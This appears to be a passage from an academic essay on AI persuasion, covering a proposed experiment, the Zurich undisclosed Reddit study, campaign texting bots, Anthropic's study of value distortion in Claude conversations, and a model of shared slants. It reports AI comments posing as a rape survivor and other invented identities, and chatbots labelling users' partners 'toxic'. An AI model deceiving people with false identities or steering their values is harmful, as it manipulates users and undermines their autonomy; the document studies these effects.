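3. The next day, each participant gets a letter answering what they wrote. An AI or a trained human writes it, using the same list of arguments and the same word limit. Half of each writer's letters carry an "AI" label and half a "human" label. A comparison group gets a letter on an unrelated subject.
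4. Participants judge the old cases and some new ones immediately, after two weeks and after six months.
5. The researchers then reveal the coin toss and the writer's instructions. They ask whether people still hold their new view and whether they accept how they came to it. Finally, they reveal the true author and ask again.

The last step matters because, on historical accounts of autonomy, people can approve of a value and still object to how they acquired it. The experiment would also need many more participants than the one in Hong Kong. If individual changes on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, it would take about 275 people per group to show that two groups differ by less than a quarter of a point.

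| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Equal shifts, and people accept both processes | The best support an experiment could give the parity argument, at least for letters like these |
| Equal shifts, but people accept the process less often under the AI label, whoever wrote the letter | People object to AI as such. The parity argument survives if this is prejudice, but not if they have a good reason, such as wanting someone who can answer for the advice |
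| Equal shifts, and people reject both processes | The AI is no worse than the human, but neither influence looks legitimate |
| A larger shift from the AI, and people accept both processes equally | No human match for the whole shift, but no sign that the extra influence wronged anyone |
| Equal shifts at first, but the AI's lasts longer | The first direct support for the suggestion by Teng and colleagues |
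| Shifts on the old cases only | The letters changed verdicts, not values |

Researchers should count objections among everyone who got a letter, not only among those who changed their minds. Suppose the AI persuades 40% of its readers and a fifth of those object to the process, while the human persuades 20% and three in ten of those object. The people the AI persuaded are less likely to object, but objectors make up 8% of all the AI's readers, compared with 6% of the human's.

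In the first step, participants say what influence they would accept before they read the letters, because the letters may also change their standards for judging it. But their earlier answers don't settle whether the influence was acceptable. If a woman says beforehand that she would never accept a one-sided letter and later approves of one, she may have learned that such letters can be fair, or the letter may have weakened a standard she was right to hold. Her reasons for changing her mind would be better evidence than her approval.

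## Persuasion by deployed systems and its effects at scale

Suppose an AI and a trained human write equally persuasive letters about favouritism at work, and both sets of readers are equally content with how their minds changed. The human might write twenty letters a day, while the AI could write to every adult in the country in the same time. An experiment that compares individual readers can't show whether this difference in scale matters, because the society around those readers stays the same.

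### McKenna's worry about quantity

Robin McKenna worries about AI persuasion even if AI is no better at persuading than a human. Building a persuasive system takes a lot of money and expertise, but whoever has one can use it on huge numbers of people at little extra cost. This view falls between that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who fears "hypersuasion" by AI that is far more persuasive than people, and that of sceptics, who expect AI to add little to existing mass media.

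McKenna describes public debate as a "marketplace of arguments". Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one person can think of them all, so people depend on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to supply them. This works well if the arguments people hear are a fair sample of those that exist. A few companies that can produce arguments in bulk could crowd out everyone else, even if their arguments were slightly worse. He thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well, because they would still decide which arguments most people heard.

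Since he wrote, AI has beaten expert humans at written persuasion. That makes his worry more serious, because a company no longer has to accept weaker arguments to get more of them.

But McKenna's argument partly conflates building a system with using one. Very few companies can build a leading model, but a small organization can rent one. One example in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning a congressional seat in West Virginia. It used chatbots to text voters, although Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" and wants to let residents block new data centres.

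Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish between building persuasive AI and using it. They think it could strengthen those who already have the most money to spend on it, or help charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. In either case, the suppliers gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. They would have this power even if every campaign had equal access to the same model.

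### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

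The researchers tested three versions of the AI. The first saw only the post. The second also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The researchers had trained the third on comments that had earned deltas. In their draft report, the success rates were about 17% for the first version, 18% for the second and 9% for the third, compared with about 3% for human users of the forum.

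This is weaker evidence than the contest with debaters. The researchers didn't randomly assign human commenters to posts, and many people on the forum only make a quick remark or ask a question. The AI accounts also used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of the AI's success may therefore have come from false testimony, which a dishonest human could also have used.

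The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after finishing it. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users in April 2025. They objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that nobody had consented. They also said the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the experiment and threatened legal action. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, but they decided not to publish.

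People who post on r/changemyview ask strangers to argue with them, so their complaint is that the strangers were invented, not that they received an argument. A human who made up a rape to win an argument would wrong them in the same way, so finding that the AI and that human were equally persuasive would not excuse either. The AI did make the deception much easier to repeat, since a small team could run many false identities at once.

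### Campaigns that text voters

American campaigns have since begun using AI to converse with voters, and companies that sell the service openly share figures on its use. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos, one vendor, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half of its 2026 target of more than 100. Its chief executive describes the product as the best volunteer a campaign has ever had, able to reply within 30 seconds in any language.

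Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Its partner Marty Santalucia told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Those rates imply long conversations with 0.5–2% of recipients, which is consistent with the company's total.

A rough calculation shows how little this might move a whole electorate. Suppose each text went to a different person, 1% of them had a long conversation, and each conversation had the full 12.9-point effect that AI had in the contest with skilled humans. The average shift among all recipients would be

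0.01 × 12.9 ≈ 0.13 points.

The real figure could be higher because one person may receive several texts. It could also be lower because nobody pays voters to keep reading, and the people who reply may already support the candidate.

Human volunteers could also handle this number of conversations. At 14 minutes each, 25,000 conversations would take about 5,800 hours, which 60 volunteers could cover in ten weeks by working 10 hours a week. So far, the AI has mainly removed the need to recruit those volunteers. That could change quickly, because a campaign that wanted ten times as many conversations would need 600 volunteers but still only one AI system.

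Some people in the texting industry object to the practice. Josh Justice, who runs a traditional texting platform, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately that they are talking to a persuasive bot. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive groups, worries about false information and about people goading a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule. Voters elsewhere may not find out that a campaign is using one. Santalucia said that clients prefer not to publicize their use of AI, partly because they don't know how the public will react. A campaign that hides its chatbot because it expects voters to object can hardly claim that they have accepted the method.

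### Why scale may be overrated

Even if an AI system can hold a million conversations, a million people may not want to talk to it. Tappin's comparison with video advertisements suggested that people's attention limits mass persuasion more than message quality does.

Chen and colleagues found in two survey experiments that chatbots were about as persuasive as traditional campaign methods, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But they also found that traditional methods currently scale better. A campaign can buy more advertising fairly easily, while it may run out of people who will talk to its chatbot long before it runs out of money.

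The cost advantage could grow if newer models are more persuasive. If conversations cost the same but persuaded twice as many people, the cost per person persuaded would halve. But a more persuasive model would not help persuade people who never reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues point to similar limits. Content varies much more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes in a text conversation about policy. They also cite *Easy to produce, hard to persuade* (Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez, 2026). Existing attitudes and limited attention have always made it hard to change many people's opinions lastingly, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

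These are good reasons to doubt that campaign chatbots will soon transform elections, but they apply much less to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Hundreds of millions of people already use these assistants every week to ask about their work, health and relationships, so the companies that make them don't have to win people's attention. If such an assistant favours one view of what a good parent or partner does, its influence may be small in each conversation but reach people who would delete a campaign's text message without reading it.

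### Value judgements in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looked for harmful influence of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They distinguished the *potential* for distortion from actual distortion. A conversation has the potential to distort a person's value judgements if the person hands moral questions over to the AI. In a severe case, the user might say that they trust only the AI's ethical guidance.

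For actual distortion of a value judgement, the researchers required evidence of two things:

1. The user took on a value or moral stance from the conversation.
2. The user later regretted or disowned it, or felt uncomfortable with it, because of the AI's influence.

Other changes could count as genuine moral learning. Signs of this included the user arguing back, reaching a view that fitted their deeper commitments, and saying something like "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". The researchers also excluded people who changed a moral view after correcting a factual mistake, and people who regretted only how an action had turned out. The classifier was to label a case "unknown" if the evidence was unclear.

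| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Actual distortion detected |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The percentages are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the middle row would imply that between 10,000 and 76,000 of them had severe potential to distort values. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

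Most of the conversations that could distort values involved verdicts about people. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable, and the AI called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" or told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them.

Finding no actual cases in 1.5 million conversations is more informative than finding none in a thousand. If the conversations were independent, the true rate of detectable cases would probably be below about 1 in 500,000, or 200 a day for the same imaginary chatbot. But that limit doesn't cover people who never told Claude about their regret.

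The researchers separately analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The classifier seems to have flagged some cases there too, since they report a lower approval rate for conversations with actual distortion of value judgements. The count of zero therefore applies only to the random sample. Users choose which conversations to rate, so the rated set can't show how common such distortion is in ordinary use.

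The two criteria are close to Christman's test of autonomy, but his test depends on how the person would react if they knew how they came to hold the value, while a Claude user can react only to what they actually know. The criteria would therefore miss someone who was content with a value that a chatbot had secretly steered them toward.

The framework also depends on a disputed view of values. The researchers hold that each person has to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering the user, even with good intentions. Someone who thinks people properly learn values from parents, teachers and friends would be less worried by an AI that gives its opinion when asked.

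The study also had no human comparison, so it measured how often Claude's users hand over moral judgements, but not whether they do so more often than they would with a friend. Friends often call each other's partners narcissists after hearing one side of a story, perhaps in more than 8% of conversations about relationships. The researchers studied only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation in isolation, and they acknowledge that their classifiers sometimes made mistakes.

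### Many independent slants or one shared slant

Even if a friend and a chatbot gave equally slanted advice, the friend's advice would reach only a few people, and another friend's might be slanted the other way.

Suppose every persuader has a *slant*, meaning how far they push their listeners towards one side of an issue compared with a balanced conversation. Slants average zero across all possible persuaders and have a standard deviation, σ, of 5 points. *M* persuaders have equal audiences, and the correlation between any two of their slants is ρ. The variance of the total is then Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ². Dividing by M² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average slant:

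σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

| Persuaders | Correlation | Typical slant across the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent humans | 0 | 0.05 points |
| 10,000 humans with some shared influences | 0.1 | 1.6 points |
| Four independent AI models | 0 | 2.5 points |
| One shared AI model | – | 5 points |

Listeners in the first and last rows each meet a persuader with a typical slant of 5 points, so an experiment that compared them individually would find no difference. But the slants of the independent humans almost cancel out across the population, so the shared model moves the population as a whole a hundred times as far as they do.

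The first row makes human persuaders look better than they are because it treats them as independent. In practice, parties give their canvassers the same script, and broadcasters give millions of people the same story to repeat at work. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between persuaders, their average slant can't fall below 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6 points, however many there are. The shared model's slant is then about three times as large as theirs, rather than a hundred times.

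The last row may also exaggerate the effect of AI. A model that tends to agree with its users doesn't push everyone in the same direction. A husband and wife might each describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot and each be told that the other is at fault. The two slants would cancel in the average, but the couple would disagree more. Conversely, four models may not be independent if their developers train them on similar data. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, their typical combined slant would be about 4 points instead of 2.5.

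A shared slant can sometimes be useful. If one model gives bad advice about vaccines, its developer can correct the advice for everybody at once, whereas nobody can correct 10,000 separate people. The formula also measures only the size of a slant, even though a slant towards a true conclusion is much less worrying than one towards a false conclusion. But for many questions about values, people will disagree about whether the conclusion is true.

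### What matched pairs cannot detect

Researchers who randomly assign one person to an AI and another to a human assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman that her town should close its small hospital. In an experiment, her husband hasn't heard the case for closure, and when she gets home he tells her about the time the emergency ward saved his brother. If the whole town uses the chatbot, he may have heard the case too, and she could lose an opposing voice even though her own conversation with the chatbot was identical.

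McKenna develops a version of this worry from Mill, who held that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. McKenna thinks this asks a lot of each individual. Most of us can get by without knowing the arguments against our views, provided that somebody we could consult knows them. He is unsure whether AI will lead to a point where nobody does, since it isn't clear why having a machine to summarize arguments would make people stop arguing. People can also ask the same machine to argue the other side. Researchers could look for early signs of this loss by testing whether people can still state the best case against their own opinion, which an agreement scale doesn't measure.

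Matched comparisons also don't show the effects of a supplier's choices, because researchers normally fix the model and its instructions. Outside the laboratory, a company can change both overnight for all its users. If a leading company decided that its model wouldn't argue for one side of a referendum, that side would immediately lose a powerful persuader everywhere people use the model. A public relations firm can also turn down a client, but the client can usually find another firm. An AI supplier's power therefore depends on whether its customers have a good alternative.

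This would be hard to solve by permitting persuasive AI only for good causes. McKenna imagines a health authority that uses it to raise vaccination rates above 95%. Someone who trusts the vaccine may see an accurate and well-meant campaign, while a sceptic may see a powerful machine used by people who are wrong. If a rule required true conclusions or good intentions, somebody would have to judge them, and the same people would disagree about who that should be.

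Influence can be legitimate towards each person it persuades and still give the public good reason to object to its combined effect. Every user of a slanted model might have had an honest conversation and be content with it, but people who never used the model could still object if one company's slant decided a vote that affected them.

Matched pairs also miss feedback between users and models. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions. Training a model only to earn approval might therefore teach it to give more moral verdicts, which users might then come to expect. Human advisers also learn to please people, but an overly agreeable friend affects only a few.

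The researchers tested whether Anthropic's training would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and chose among them using a standard preference model, which scores replies during training. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones, so this part of the training didn't seem to worsen the problem or correct it.

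User feedback may correct the mistakes that people notice, since approval was much lower in conversations where people regretted an action or a value judgement. But approval was higher than average where people had come to believe something false. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this rise, but so could a change in who uses Claude, what they are willing to tell it or which conversations they rate.

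NPR describes campaign bots that learn what each voter wants and pass it on for use in later messages. Human canvassers also take notes, but an AI records every word, and a campaign can revise the AI's instructions for all later conversations the same evening. A source-matched comparison tests the AI and the human on a single evening, before either has learned from the exchange, so it doesn't measure the effect of this feedback.

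To study these effects, researchers would have to randomize groups instead of individuals. They could give everyone in some workplaces or towns the same assistant, provide several different assistants in others, and leave a third set unchanged. After a year, they could compare average opinions, the spread of opinions and the range of arguments people could state. This would cost much more than an online experiment, because each workplace or town would count as roughly one observation, however many people it had. Researchers would also need consent from people who would feel the effects without using the assistant, and that consent is hard to obtain.
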